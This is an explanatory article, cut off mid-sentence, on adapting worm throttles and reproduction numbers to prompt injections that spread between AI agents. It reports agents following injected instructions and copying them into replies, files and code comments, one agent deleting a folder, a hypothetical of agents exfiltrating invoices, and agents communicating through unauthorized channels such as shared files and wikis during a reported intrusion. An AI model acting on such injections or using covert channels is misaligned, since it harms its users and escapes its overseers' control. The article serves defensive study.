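# Applying worm throttles and reproduction numbers to networks of AI agents

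## How worm throttles and reproduction numbers work

A worm throttle is a program that limits how quickly a computer can contact other computers it has not contacted recently. Researchers at Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol developed it in the early 2000s, when worms had begun to cross the internet faster than people could respond. The reproduction number, which epidemiologists write as R, is the average number of new cases that one case causes. Neither tool depends on knowing exactly what is spreading, so both are worth trying on instructions that pass from one AI agent to another.

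### Worms, agents and prompt injection

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network with little or no human help. Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, describe a cycle in which a worm scans for machines with a particular weakness, exploits that weakness to get in, and transfers a copy of itself, which then starts scanning too. Their work refers repeatedly to two worms, Nimda and Slammer. Nimda caused a major outbreak in 2001. Slammer appeared in January 2003 and, by an estimate they cite, infected 75,000 machines in 30 minutes.

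An AI agent is a language model that reads inputs, calls tools and acts over many steps with little human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating tasks to other agents as examples of what agents do. Delegation and shared files matter most for spread because they let one agent's output become another agent's input.

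Prompt injection means instructions hidden in content an agent reads, which the agent follows as if its user had given them. An attacker can plant them in a website or a database. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such attacks particularly difficult to defend against because neither the user nor the developer controls the content that carries them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, adds that a language model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. It suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can trick into using its powers for the outsider's benefit. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes how one compromised agent can spread the problem by injecting instructions into messages that other agents read.

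"AI worm" can mean either text that spreads from agent to agent, the subject of *AgentWorm* (2026), or malware that uses a model to break into computers, like the prototype described in the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*. The following sections are mainly about the first kind.

### The throttle, step by step

Antivirus programs of the early 2000s mostly recognized a worm by its signature, a distinctive piece of its code. Somebody had to write that signature after the worm appeared, and a fast worm could spread through a network in the meantime. *Throttling Viruses* (Williamson, 2002) used a worm's behavior instead. An infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. Williamson assumed that an uninfected machine makes connections at a lower rate and tends to go back to machines it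 has contacted recently. If both assumptions hold, a filter can slow rapid connections to new machines without disrupting ordinary work much.

Twycross and Williamson built the throttle for TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and most email. To open a TCP connection, a machine sends a short request packet containing the destination's address. The throttle reads each outgoing request packet and handles it as follows.

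1. It compares the address with the working set, a list of up to five recently contacted addresses. A packet for an address on the list leaves at once.
2. If the address is not on the list but the list has a free place, the throttle adds the address and lets the packet leave.
3. If the address is not on the list and the list is full, the packet goes into a delay queue.
4. Once a second, the throttle releases the packet at the head of the queue, along with any others bound for the same address. That address joins the working set and the oldest member drops out. If the queue is empty and the working set is full, the oldest member drops out anyway, which frees a place for the next new address.

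Suppose a machine's working set holds A, B, C, D and E, and it requests F and G in quick succession. The throttle releases the request to F at the next clock tick, and F replaces A on the list. A second later it releases the request to G, which replaces B. If the machine then requests A, the throttle treats A as new because it is no longer on the list, even though the two were in contact moments earlier. The length of the list therefore determines how often the throttle delays requests. With a list of one, every request except an immediate repeat would count as new.

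The rule does not limit connections to the five familiar machines, but over any long stretch it limits connections to new machines to about one a second. It delays excess connections rather than discarding them, so if it delays a legitimate one by mistake, the user only has to wait briefly.

The settings for web traffic, a working set of five and one release a second, came from measurement. Williamson, Twycross and two colleagues described the method in the trade magazine *Virus Bulletin* in 2003. They recorded normal traffic, ran it through a simulated throttle at many settings, and plotted the combinations of working set size and release rate that produced the same average delay. They recommended the settings at the bend in that curve, where both values are small. Other protocols need different settings. The throttle also has a version for email, and *Virus throttling instant messaging*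 adapts it to chat programs.

The group also tested these settings on three users, throttling all their TCP connections for two months. About 98% of more than 80,000 connections went through with no delay, and the longest wait was five seconds, which happened once. The trial was small, and the report that the users noticed nothing is anecdotal, but the figures fit both of Williamson's assumptions. Those assumptions fail for some uninfected machines. *Virus Bulletin* names network scanners, web crawlers, notification services and the servers that look up internet addresses, all of which contact many different machines at a high rate, so a throttle cannot tell them from a worm by their contact pattern.

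### How quickly it stops a worm

Fast worms try to contact far more machines per second than normal machines do. Williamson told ITBusiness.ca, a Canadian technology news site, that an ordinary machine connects to about one different machine a second, while Nimda makes around 400 attempts a second and Slammer makes 800 to 1,000. Published figures for Nimda vary. Twycross and Williamson give around 200 a second in their text and 120 in their table of results, and *Virus Bulletin* gives 300 to 400. Even the lowest figure is about a hundred times the normal rate.

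A gap that wide makes a worm behind a throttle easy to detect. If it attempts 120 new connections a second and the throttle releases one, the queue grows by 119 every second. Twycross and Williamson therefore had the throttle refuse all further connection requests from a machine once its queue reached 100 packets. In the two-month trial, ordinary use never put more than five packets in the queue, far below the limit.

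They timed the rule by infecting a machine with the real Nimda, and then running a harmless test worm whose scanning rate they could set. They also tested Slammer against a version of the throttle for UDP, the simpler protocol that Slammer used. The table combines their results with the slower test-worm runs that *Virus Bulletin* reports. The third column gives the calculated time for a queue of 100 to fill if attempts arrive evenly and one leaves each second.

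| Worm | Attempts per second | Expected time to stop | Measured time to stop | Connections let out first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test worm | 2 | 100 s | 106.1 s | 104 |
| Test worm | 5 | 25 s | 26.5 s | 25 |
| Test worm | 10 | 11.1 s | 11.2 s | 11 |
| Test worm | 20 | 5.3 s | 5.44 s | 5 |
| Test worm | 100 | 1.0 s | 0.91 s | 1 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.84 s | 0.25 s | 1 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.12 s | 0.02 s | 0 |

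The arithmetic fits well up to about 100 attempts a second. Above that, the queue filled sooner than it would have with an even flow, probably because the attempts came in bursts. A queue that reaches 100 in a quarter of a second implies roughly 400 attempts a second, which may also be why the published rates for Nimda disagree.

The number of connections a worm makes before the cutoff, shown in the last column, matters more than the stopping time. Nimda made only one, but a worm making two attempts a second made 104. A worm that makes at most one attempt a second never builds up a queue, so the throttle never stops it. The *Virus Bulletin* article acknowledges that slow viruses would pass through the throttle without delay, and leaves them to other defenses.

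A throttle protects other machines from its host but does not keep the host from catching the worm, so stopping one machine does not necessarily stop an outbreak. In their second test, Twycross and Williamson connected 16 vulnerable machines, infected one with Nimda, and varied how many had throttles, with ten runs for each setting. Without throttles, Nimda reached all 16 machines in just over 20 minutes. Putting throttles on a quarter or half of the machines hardly changed that time, but Nimda did not spread when all of them had throttles.

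The two accounts differ on the intermediate case, where 12 of the 16 machines had throttles. Twycross and Williamson write that Nimda reached about half the machines in the first 20 minutes and had not reached all of them after 70. *Virus Bulletin* reports that it infected every machine in about an hour. In both accounts, the throttles slowed the worm considerably but did not contain it, because each unthrottled machine could keep infecting others for as long as it ran. The *Virus Bulletin* article calls this a harsh test because Nimda preferentially targets machines on its own local network.

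### The reproduction number

The 16-machine test lacks a number for predicting whether an outbreak will grow. The reproduction number, R, serves this purpose. *Modeling Epidemics on Multiplex Networks* (2025) gives the common definition of the basic reproduction number as the average number of secondary cases from one infectious individual in a population where everyone else is susceptible. It must exceed 1 for an epidemic to spread. As an outbreak uses up its susceptible targets, the average number of new cases per case falls below the basic reproduction number.

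Researchers have begun to apply reproduction numbers to AI agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) defines R as the average number of other agents that one infected agent infects. In its simulated outbreaks, early values of R ranged from 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. The paper presents these values as indicative, with only three runs per model.

The simplest formula for R has three factors:

R = new contacts per unit of time × transmission probability × time infectious

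For agents, a contact occurs when content produced by one agent enters another agent's context, the text the model receives as input. The transmission probability is the chance that one contact with an infected source infects an uninfected agent. The time infectious runs from when an agent can first pass the infection on until someone cleans the agent or shuts it down. If operators clean a fixed share of infected agents each day, the average time infectious is one divided by that share, so cleaning 20% a day gives an average of five days. The contact rate and the time infectious must use the same unit of time, which cancels out when they are multiplied, so R has no unit.

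Suppose an infected agent makes 4 new contacts a day, each contact has a 0.1 chance of infecting the recipient, and the agent stays infectious for 5 days. Then

R = 4 × 0.1 × 5 = 2

One case leads on average to 2 new cases, those 2 to 4 more, and those to 8, for as long as uninfected agents remain plentiful. Now let a throttle hold the agent to 1 new contact a day:

R = 1 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

One case now leads to half a case on average, that half to a quarter, and so on, for an average total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 cases, including the first. For any R below 1, the average total is 1 / (1 − R), which rises steeply as R approaches 1. An R of 0.9 gives 10 cases, and an R of 0.99 gives 100. In the example, R falls below 1 once the limit is under 2 new contacts a day, but an operator who sets it just under 2 should still expect large clusters.

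These are averages, and single outbreaks vary around them. At R = 2, the first agent makes 20 contacts in its five days. If each contact has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, there is a 12% chance (0.9^20) that the agent infects nobody. A single introduction that dies out is therefore poor evidence that R is below 1.

The lower R in the example also depends on emptying the throttle's queue during cleanup, because a throttle delays excess contacts rather than deleting them. Over five days the agent attempts 20 new contacts, the throttle releases 5, and 15 are still waiting when the operator cleans the agent. If the operator then lets the queue drain, all 20 contacts eventually arrive and R is back at 2.

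The Hewlett-Packard throttle reduces two factors in this formula. The timed release lowers the rate of new contacts, and the stopping rule shortens the time a machine is infectious. The product of these two factors is the number of new contacts an infected machine makes before the cutoff, shown in the last column of the table above. Suppose one address in 50 belongs to a vulnerable machine. At 20 attempts a second, the test worm makes 5 connections before the cutoff, so its R is 0.1 and the outbreak dies out. At 2 attempts a second, with the same throttle settings, it makes 104 connections, so its R is about 2 and the outbreak grows.

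If throttled machines pass on almost nothing and the worm picks targets at random, throttling three quarters of the machines cuts the average R to about a quarter of its old value. That brings R below 1 if it began at 3, but not if it began at 8. Nimda's R was probably high, because an unthrottled infected machine kept scanning for as long as it ran, so that much throttling might not have stopped it. This simple average works only under random mixing. If some agents both catch and pass on more infections than others, R needs a fuller calculation.

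The formula counts only new contacts. Leaving out repeat contacts matters little for a scanning worm, because a machine without the vulnerability is as safe on the second probe as on the first. But a language model can respond differently to the same text, so an agent that ignored an injected instruction once may follow it later. Repeat contacts can therefore spread infection among agents, and a throttle lets them through without delay.

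## Finding what counts as a new contact between agents

A worm throttle decides whether a connection is new by comparing its destination address with a short list of recent ones. Agents have no single equivalent address. They send messages, open documents, call tools and create other agents, and each of these can bring one agent's output into another's context. To count new contacts, an operator has to choose what to treat as the address in each channel and whose history to compare it with.

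### Hosts and addresses

A worm's host is a computer. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, a study from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) treat one agent in one session as the host, rather than the model. They study unsafe plans that pass between agents, whether or not an attacker planted them. Such a plan is in the text a session is working from and doesn't change the model's weights, so one model can run an infected session and a clean one at the same time. Resetting a session clears the infection but does not make the session immune.

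Sessions are a poor basis for contact history, though. Many agents start a new session for every task, and with an empty history every first message looks new. The throttle also lets new addresses through at once while its list has free places, so an infected agent that kept starting new sessions would get five undelayed contacts each time. It is safer to tie the history to something that lasts longer, such as the account the sessions run under, but a newly infected session then inherits all the familiar contacts of earlier sessions.

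The table sets out one workable mapping for each channel. "Helper" means an agent that another agent creates to do part of its task.

| Channel | Host | Address | What makes the contact new | What the count misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message | The session that sends or reads it | Mailbox, account or chat channel | No recent message to that recipient, or from that sender | Replies to known correspondents; many readers behind one address |
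| Document | The session that writes or opens it | The document and the author of its latest version | The reader has opened nothing recent by that author | A stranger's text that a familiar author copied in; readers the writer never named |
| Tool call | The session that makes the call | The tool plus the destination in the request | No recent call with that tool to that destination | Strangers' text on a familiar site |
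| Delegation | The creating session and the helper's session | The helper's identifier, or its role | Every helper if the address is the identifier; the first in each role if it is the role | With roles, spread to later helpers; with either, results that helpers send back |

Messages are the closest equivalent to network connections, since the sender names a recipient. The main difference is that one address can have many readers. If 40 agents read a Slack channel, a single post there can produce 40 contacts. An operator should replace a group address with its list of members before counting fan-out, the number of distinct recipients an agent reaches in a given time.

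When agents share documents, contact happens only when one agent reads what another wrote, which may be weeks later and by an agent the writer has had no earlier contact with. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, reports a demonstration by Håkon Måløy with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. When a user drew on an infected document as a source, Copilot copied its hidden instructions into the new file, which could then infect others in the same way. Microsoft confirmed the behavior, and two attempts to fix it failed. In a record of writes, such a file looks like any other document saved to a usual place. A record of reads is more informative, provided it includes who wrote each version, because a familiar document may have gained a new author since it was last read.

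A tool call counts as a contact if its response can contain text another agent wrote, as a web page or search result can. Many calls don't meet this test, such as a call to a calculator that returns only a number. Identifying contacts by site name is a reasonable compromise between using the tool's name, which could treat the entire web as one contact, and using the full page address, which would make every page a new contact. However, a familiar forum or code repository can still contain text from any number of unfamiliar authors.

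Delegation has no close parallel among worms, because a worm needs an existing machine to infect, while an agent that delegates creates the next host itself. Counting contacts by the helper's identifier makes every delegation a new contact, so an agent that splits a job among 20 helpers resembles a scanning worm. Counting by role removes that false alarm but also hides an infection that passes from the agent to all 20. Helpers also send back results, which may include text from pages that only the helper has read, so each delegation needs at least two log entries, one for the instructions and one for the result.

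An agent can also pass instructions to itself. When a long task fills the context, many agent systems have the model summarize its work and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. Software developer Simon Willison highlights an OpenAI report of models in training that subverted themselves through these summaries. This is not a contact, because no second agent is involved. But an infection can persist through the summary after the text that introduced it is gone, and counting new contacts would not reveal this.

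### Incoming and outgoing contacts

The Hewlett-Packard throttle counts only outgoing connection requests. This suits worms because an infected machine has to open connections to find new victims. An agent's outgoing contacts also indicate how far it could spread an infection, but agents catch injections by reading, so incoming contacts are needed to indicate how often an agent risks catching one.

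An agent's numbers of new incoming and new outgoing contacts can be very different. Suppose a research agent reads pages from 50 unfamiliar sites in a day and reports every day to the same manager. It has 50 new incoming contacts and no new outgoing ones, so a throttle of the original kind would not slow it. The same throttle would slow a notification agent that sends a fixed text to 1,000 new customers and reads nothing in return, even though none of those customers can infect it.

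First-time sources therefore belong in the count alongside first-time recipients. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) says injected content can arrive in emails, web pages, tool responses and code repositories. OpenAI's own tests suggest that such content is harder to resist than a hostile request from the user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports, from an August update, that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, which come in the user's own message, and on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which come in material a tool supplies. The related models Terra and Luna failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of the indirect attacks. The direct and indirect attacks came from different tests, so the gap is only a rough guide, and the figures do not measure the chance of a breach in real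 use.

Logging both directions can count the same email twice, once as an outgoing event for the sender and once as an incoming event for the reader. A throttle can use each agent's lists unchanged, but a network-wide total should match the two entries and count them as one contact, at the time the email is read. An email that no agent opens appears only in the sender's log and does not become a contact.

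### Four rules applied to one log

Whether a contact is new also depends on which parties count as the same. Four possible rules are:

- **By recipient.** An outgoing contact is new if the agent has not recently sent anything to that recipient.
- **By owner.** An outgoing contact is new if the agent has not recently sent anything to any recipient belonging to the same person or organization.
- **By author.** An incoming contact is new if the agent has not recently read anything by that author.
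- **By tool and destination.** A tool call is new if the agent has not recently used that tool with that destination.

This example uses an invented log for a purchasing agent at a company called Oak, which buys from a company called Birch. The agent's history starts empty, except that Oak counts as a familiar owner, and nothing drops out of it during the log. A dash means the rule does not apply to the event.

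| Event | Recipient | Owner | Author | Tool and destination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Reads an email from Birch's sales agent | – | – | new | new |
| 2. Replies to the sales agent | new | new | – | new |
| 3. Emails Birch's delivery agent | new | familiar | – | new |
| 4. Opens a price list by Oak's finance agent in a shared folder | – | – | new | new |
| 5. Opens a contract by an outside consultant's agent in the same folder | – | – | new | familiar |
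| 6. Saves a summary to the same folder | – | – | – | new |
| 7. Creates a helper to compare prices | new | familiar | – | new |
| 8. Creates a second helper for the same job | new | familiar | – | familiar |
| 9. Reads a second email from Birch's sales agent, which carries an injection | – | – | familiar | familiar |
| 10. Replies to the sales agent, and the reply carries the injection | familiar | familiar | – | familiar |
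| **New contacts** | **4** | **1** | **3** | **6** |

The same ten events can yield one to six new contacts depending on how they are counted, so a limit such as "three new contacts an hour" is ambiguous until the operator states the rule. The counts also differ in what they leave out.

Counting by recipient is closest to the original throttle. Half of its total here comes from the two helpers, so an agent that delegates heavily would be delayed for doing its job. The rule also doesn't count event 6, because a saved file has no named recipient, even if every agent at Oak later reads it.

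The owner rule gives the lowest count and probably the fewest needless delays. But it doesn't count contacts inside Oak, so an injection could pass through every agent there without producing a new contact. That may be acceptable to an operator who mainly wants to keep an infection from leaving the company. The owner has to be the person or organization in charge of the recipient, because if it were the mail provider, millions of unrelated people would count as a single familiar party.

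Of the four rules, only the author rule counts event 5, where a stranger's text appears in a folder the agent already uses. But the rule depends on reliable records of authorship, and a forged name defeats it. If the log also recorded the agent reading each helper's result, the author rule's count would rise from three to five.

Tool and destination are often the easiest to obtain, because an agent's tool calls usually contain both. But the high total is misleading. Events 1 and 4 count as new only because the agent had not used its inbox or the folder before. Later uses of either would not count as new, no matter how many strangers send email or add files.

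Event 2 counts as new by recipient because the agent had just read an email from the sales agent but had never written to it. If incoming mail also made its sender a familiar recipient, the recipient total would fall to three and ordinary replies would be delayed less often. But any outsider could then become a familiar recipient by writing first. Keeping separate histories for senders and recipients avoids this.

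For most networks, the sensible starting point is to count outgoing contacts by recipient and incoming contacts by author, and to report the totals separately. In this log, there are four outgoing contacts and three incoming. Adding them would hide the difference between two risks, since an agent with seven new sources needs different treatment from one with seven new recipients.

Events 9 and 10 are the only ones that involve an injection, and none of the four rules counts either of them.

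### Replies to known correspondents

OpenAI has produced the same pattern in simulation. On 25 September 2026 it published a post titled *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*, about injections that get an agent to copy them into its own output. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, dates the finding to 27 June. It came from work with GPT-Red, a model OpenAI built to attack its other models. OpenAI says GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again.

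CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade press report, quotes OpenAI on how it set up the attack. OpenAI gave the attacking model a typical injection goal and added the condition that the injection must also make the target repeat it on a public output channel. The targets worked on simulated tasks, with an emphasis on tasks that use connectors, the tools that link an agent to services such as email and calendars.

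In the simplest example, a user asks an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and arrange a session. The email contains an injection. The agent follows it and includes a copy of the injection in its reply to the trainer's assistant. The injection also makes the agent write its answer in Spanish, which is harmless.

The destination of that reply is not suspicious, because the user asked for the reply and it went to the party that had just written. If the two had corresponded before, the count of new contacts is zero whether we count by recipient, by owner, by author, or by tool and destination. If the trainer's assistant had been a stranger, the author rule would have counted the incoming email, and the recipient rule would have counted the reply as one ordinary new contact.

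The original throttle has a similar gap. It checks only outgoing requests to open a connection, so it misses replies, which travel over connections that other machines opened. This matters little for a scanning worm, which opens its own connections, but an injection can spread in a reply as easily as in any other message.

Because of such replies, the simple formula for R, which counts only new contacts, can be badly wrong. If an infected agent only answers correspondents it already knows, the formula gives an R of 0, however many of them it infects. For agents, R therefore has to include every contact, new or familiar, that delivers the content carrying the infection. The count of new contacts is still useful for setting a throttle, but it can't be used to rule out an outbreak.

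An injection that passes only between familiar parties could still spread beyond a small group, because each agent has its own regular correspondents. If A regularly writes to B, B to C and C to D, the injection could travel from A to D without any of them making a new contact. How far it got would depend on whether each agent followed and copied it.

The other examples in OpenAI's post would affect the counts differently. In one, an agent deleted a folder of reports and then copied the injection into a file. The copy had no recipient until somebody opened the file. Cross also reports replication through code comments, where the next reader would be any agent that works on the same code.

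In a test on Slack described by CBINEWS, a series of seemingly relevant reads drew the agent away from the user's task, and it then sent messages to specified recipients and reposted the injection. A novelty count could help here, because the intermediate reads might involve unfamiliar authors and the specified recipients might be new to the agent. But a count of new destinations would not include a repost in a familiar channel, even though the repost would reach everyone who reads that channel.

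In the email and file tests, the targets were internal research versions based on GPT-5.4-mini, and a GPT-Red-style attacker built on the same model found the injections. In the Slack test, the target and the attacker were both GPT-5.5, with the attacker running in OpenAI's Codex agent software. None of the targets was GPT-5.6, the model OpenAI was training against such attacks when it made the discovery.

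As Cross points out, the published examples also show only a single agent reproducing an injection, not a chain of agents. The email could start an outbreak only if the correspondent also had an agent that read the reply, followed the injection and copied it again. OpenAI observed no effects outside simulated tool calls and found no sign of such injections in real security incidents. It trained the attacker specifically to achieve replication, so the examples show that replication is possible but not how often an ordinary injection would replicate.

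OpenAI has since added self-replication to the goals GPT-Red pursues during training and expects future models to resist it better. Better resistance would lower the transmission probability but would not change the contact count, because the reply would still go to the same correspondent.

### Possible contacts and actual contacts

All of these counts assume that the operator knows which channels exist. Agents that are supposed to work separately may still have a way to reach each other, and a log of approved channels will not show that. Wu and colleagues looked for such channels in 14 deployment cases from 15 public code repositories. These were set-ups for evaluating agents, where each run is meant to be independent. The team examined 70 source and documentation files and ran five probes on its own machines.

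The clearest opening was in the default Docker set-up of mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent. Docker runs programs in containers, which keep each program's files and processes apart. But mini-SWE-agent did not give each run its own network, so Docker placed the containers on its default shared network, the bridge. The researchers started a small service in one container and tried to read from it in another, using only the agent's normal means of running commands. Before the transfer, an attempted read failed, as it should have. The second container then received three newly generated markers exactly, although the containers shared no folder.

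Turning off networking for the receiving container blocked the transfer, and the container could still run local commands. Harbor, another system for running agent evaluations, blocked the direct route by default. It creates a separate network for each project. When the researchers repeated the test on Harbor, the sender could read its own marker, but the receiver's request timed out. Inspect, a third evaluation system, disables networking in the Docker configurations it generates, according to its source code.

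Runs that are isolated from each other on the network can still make contact through shared files, applications or accounts. In the scoring stage of SWE-bench Pro, a test of coding agents, two attempts at the same task had differently named result files but used the same workspace, so one attempt could overwrite the other's work. Some browser-based tests gave separate runs the same web applications and accounts. The researchers list these as a possible channel, partly limited by scheduling rules that keep some tasks from running together. An object that persists in a shared application can connect two runs that never overlap in time. By contrast, the retail test in τ-bench, which simulates customer service, loaded an independent copy of its data for each trial.

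In Wu and colleagues' proposed epidemic model, one of these openings becomes a contact only when the receiving session imports something the other session produced. Their probes did not test whether agents would do that, because they supplied the other container's address themselves and no language model took part. The researchers also chose the 14 cases deliberately, so the audit cannot show how common such openings are.

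OpenAI reported that models in its cybersecurity evaluations communicated through unauthorized channels during the incident that led to the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) describes agents using an OpenAI file-sharing service as a message board in that incident, and OpenAI agents using a public wiki the same way in another. A recipient rule would not count a post on such a board, because the post has no addressed recipient. It is unclear how the agents came to gather in the same places. The possible explanations Wu and colleagues consider include a hidden channel, common task inputs, and independent discovery.

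An operator can check for both possible and actual contact by adapting the marker test:

1. Generate a random marker and confirm that a second run cannot already read it.
2. Place the marker in the first run, then try to read it from the second through every tool and shared service that the second run can use.
3. Repeat the test after the first run has ended, to find stores that persist between runs.
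4. Search the second run's ordinary logs for material that the first run produced. Only these reads count as contacts.

The logs for the last step need to record the real destination of each request. In the mini-SWE-agent probe, both containers used the ordinary command tool, so a log that recorded only "command line" would show a familiar tool and no new contact. A monitor on the second container's network connection would record a new address the first time that container reached the first one. For this kind of contact, the original throttle's definition works unchanged.

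## Deciding which agents are infected when the wording changes

A contact log shows which agents could have caught an injection, but not which did. To find out, an operator needs a case definition, a written rule for deciding whether an agent counts as infected. For a computer worm the rule can be short, because the worm's program is either on the machine or it isn't. An agent may read an injection and ignore it, follow it once, or save it and follow it for months. It may also pass the instruction on in new words. Two auditors with different rules can read the same logs and disagree about whether an outbreak is growing.

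### Choosing the unit

The definition has to start with what counts as one agent. Wu and colleagues count sessions, which works for agents that start every task with no saved memory. But many agents keep notes or standing instructions between sessions, and counting their sessions overstates how many agents are infected. An agent that saves an injection on Monday and starts eight sessions on Tuesday would add eight cases, even though no other agent was infected.

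Counting model versions is too coarse, because a thousand sessions of one model, some infected and some clean, would count as a single case. It makes sense only if an infection reaches the model's weights, for example because a developer trains the next version on text that infected agents wrote. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) raises that possibility, but its experiments deal with ideas and instructions that stay in an agent's context and files.

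For most networks, the best unit is the agent with its lasting memory, so all sessions that load the same saved files count as one agent. The contact log can still record individual sessions if each entry also lists the agent the session belongs to.

### Exposed, infected and recovered

An exposed agent has read the injection but has not acted on it or passed it on. (Epidemiologists usually reserve "exposed" for someone who has caught a disease but cannot spread it yet.) An infected agent shows the injected behavior and can pass it on. A recovered agent has stopped the behavior and no longer has the injected instruction anywhere it will read again.

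Published definitions differ on when an exposed agent counts as infected. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, a session enters a "rogue state" when it proposes or carries out a prohibited action, and recovers when it recognizes what it is doing and stops. A session can enter this state without saving anything or telling any other agent. Their benchmark is stricter, scoring only the prohibited actions that an agent carries out.

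*AgentWorm*, which tests attacks on the open-source agent software OpenClaw, sets three conditions, and an agent must meet all of them:

- **Persistence.** The instruction is in the agent's core configuration file, so it survives a restart.
- **Execution.** The agent follows it automatically at the start of every session.
- **Propagation.** The agent passes the complete instruction to other agents during its ordinary exchanges, with no further help from the attacker.

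To see how much the choice matters, suppose an injection tells agents to copy invoices to an outside address and to ask other agents to do the same. A company has 20 agents with lasting memory and finds the following in its logs.

| Agents | What the logs show | Read it | Proposed or did it | Meet all three conditions | Did it and passed it on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Never read the injection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
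| 4 | Read it and did nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Saved it in their startup instructions but have not acted on it | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Proposed copying an invoice, but a permission check refused | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Copied an invoice in one session, saved nothing, told nobody | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Copied an invoice and told other agents to, but saved nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | Saved it, follow it at every start, and pass it on in full | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
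| **20** | **Total** | **14** | **8** | **2** | **5** |

The rogue-state definition gives eight cases, or seven if only completed actions count, while the three *AgentWorm* conditions give two. The *AgentWorm* count suits a study of lasting control over an agent, but it is a poor basis for R because it leaves out three agents that spread the instruction without saving it. Any agent they infected would seem to have no source.

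The last column fits the definition of an infected agent most closely. It leaves out the two agents that copied an invoice but did not pass the instruction on. These dead ends add to the damage but not to the spread. An operator can include or exclude dead ends when calculating R, as long as the same rule covers both sources and recipients. Suppose each agent that passes the instruction on causes four others to act, and two of those four also pass it on. If the operator counts only agents that pass it on, each case causes two more, so R is 2. If the operator counts every agent that acts, half the cases cause four each and half cause none, so R is again 2. But counting every agent that acts as a recipient, and only those that pass the instruction on as sources, gives an R of 4.

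The two agents that saved the instruction without acting on it are still exposed and could become infected at the next restart. Where the text is stored affects how likely that is. In an experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents with the injected content in their startup instructions infected the next agent in 55% of trials. The rate was lower, at 17%, for agents that had stored it only in other files, mostly because they never mentioned it. Finding the text somewhere in an agent's files is therefore weak evidence that the agent can pass it on.

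An agent that no longer shows signs of infection may still be infected, since its next session may reload the instruction. Restarting the agent and checking again is a practical test for this. In the same experiments, agents that carried a warning about self-spreading ideas sometimes persuaded an infected agent to rewrite its startup instructions. One agent that recovered this way kept a note describing the injection and its tactics. A search for the injection's vocabulary could easily flag that note and wrongly count the agent as infected.

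For the invoice injection, a usable definition might be: "An agent account, including all sessions that load its memory, is infected if since March 1 it has (1) copied or tried to copy an invoice to an unauthorized outside address and (2) put the instruction to do so, in any wording or language, where another agent can read it." To count the case toward R, the auditor also needs evidence that the agent got the instruction from another infected agent.

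### Tracing an instruction through different wordings

That evidence is easier to find for worms, because a signature matches most copies byte for byte. An agent writes its own messages, so the wording can change as an instruction spreads. Suppose one agent is told to copy invoices to an outside address. It may write a note that "the auditor gets copies" and mention this in Spanish to a second agent, which then starts copying invoices. The behavior has spread, but the original order, the note and the Spanish message have no phrase in common.

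The simplest way to trace descent is still to look for shared text. Papadopoulos and colleagues used 6-grams, which are short overlapping runs of text, and measured the proportion of each new copy's 6-grams that also appeared in the original. They followed four injections through 20 hops, where a hop is one passage from an agent to the next. To simplify the comparison, they let only the startup instructions survive between hops. All four injections were still spreading at the end. Two survived mostly as identical copies, and a third kept only part of its original text. The fourth had split into two groups, one of which no longer resembled the original. A search for the original wording would have missed every infected agent in that group.

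Text matching can also suggest an outbreak where there is none. The same researchers searched about 700,000 posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found about 2,000 that seemed designed to spread themselves. They grouped related posts by shared links and unusual names, by 10-grams, and by similarity of meaning. All three methods produced essentially the same clusters. These looked at first like successful spread, but one or a few accounts had written most of the posts in each. In the most prominent cluster, seven accounts posted at matching intervals, and other activity soon died away when they stopped. The posts had a common origin, but there was no sign of spread between agents beyond the first hop.

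**Similarity of embeddings** handles paraphrase better. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. This method typically errs by matching texts that share a topic but give different instructions. For example, "Copy invoices to this address" and "never copy invoices to this address" are likely to get a high similarity score. Warnings are a realistic source of such errors. In the *Mind Viruses* experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the injection from its own instructions and warned the other agent about it.

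The auditor also has to choose how similar the wording must be for an agent to count as infected. Suppose five agents with confirmed infections write to 40 others, and thorough testing would show that six of the 40 became infected. The true R for this generation is 6 / 5 = 1.2. The table gives invented results for an auditor who relies on similarity alone.

| Similarity threshold | Agents flagged | Infected among them | Infected agents missed | Apparent R |
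| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 0.80 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 0.70 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 2.4 |

Loosening the threshold triples the estimated R, from below 1 to well above 1, although the outbreak is the same. The estimate in the middle row is nearly right partly by luck, because its two false cases and one missed case almost cancel out. Over several generations, a looser threshold would also count some uninfected agents as sources, so R might rise less steeply than it does here.

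Checking a sample by hand allows a correction:

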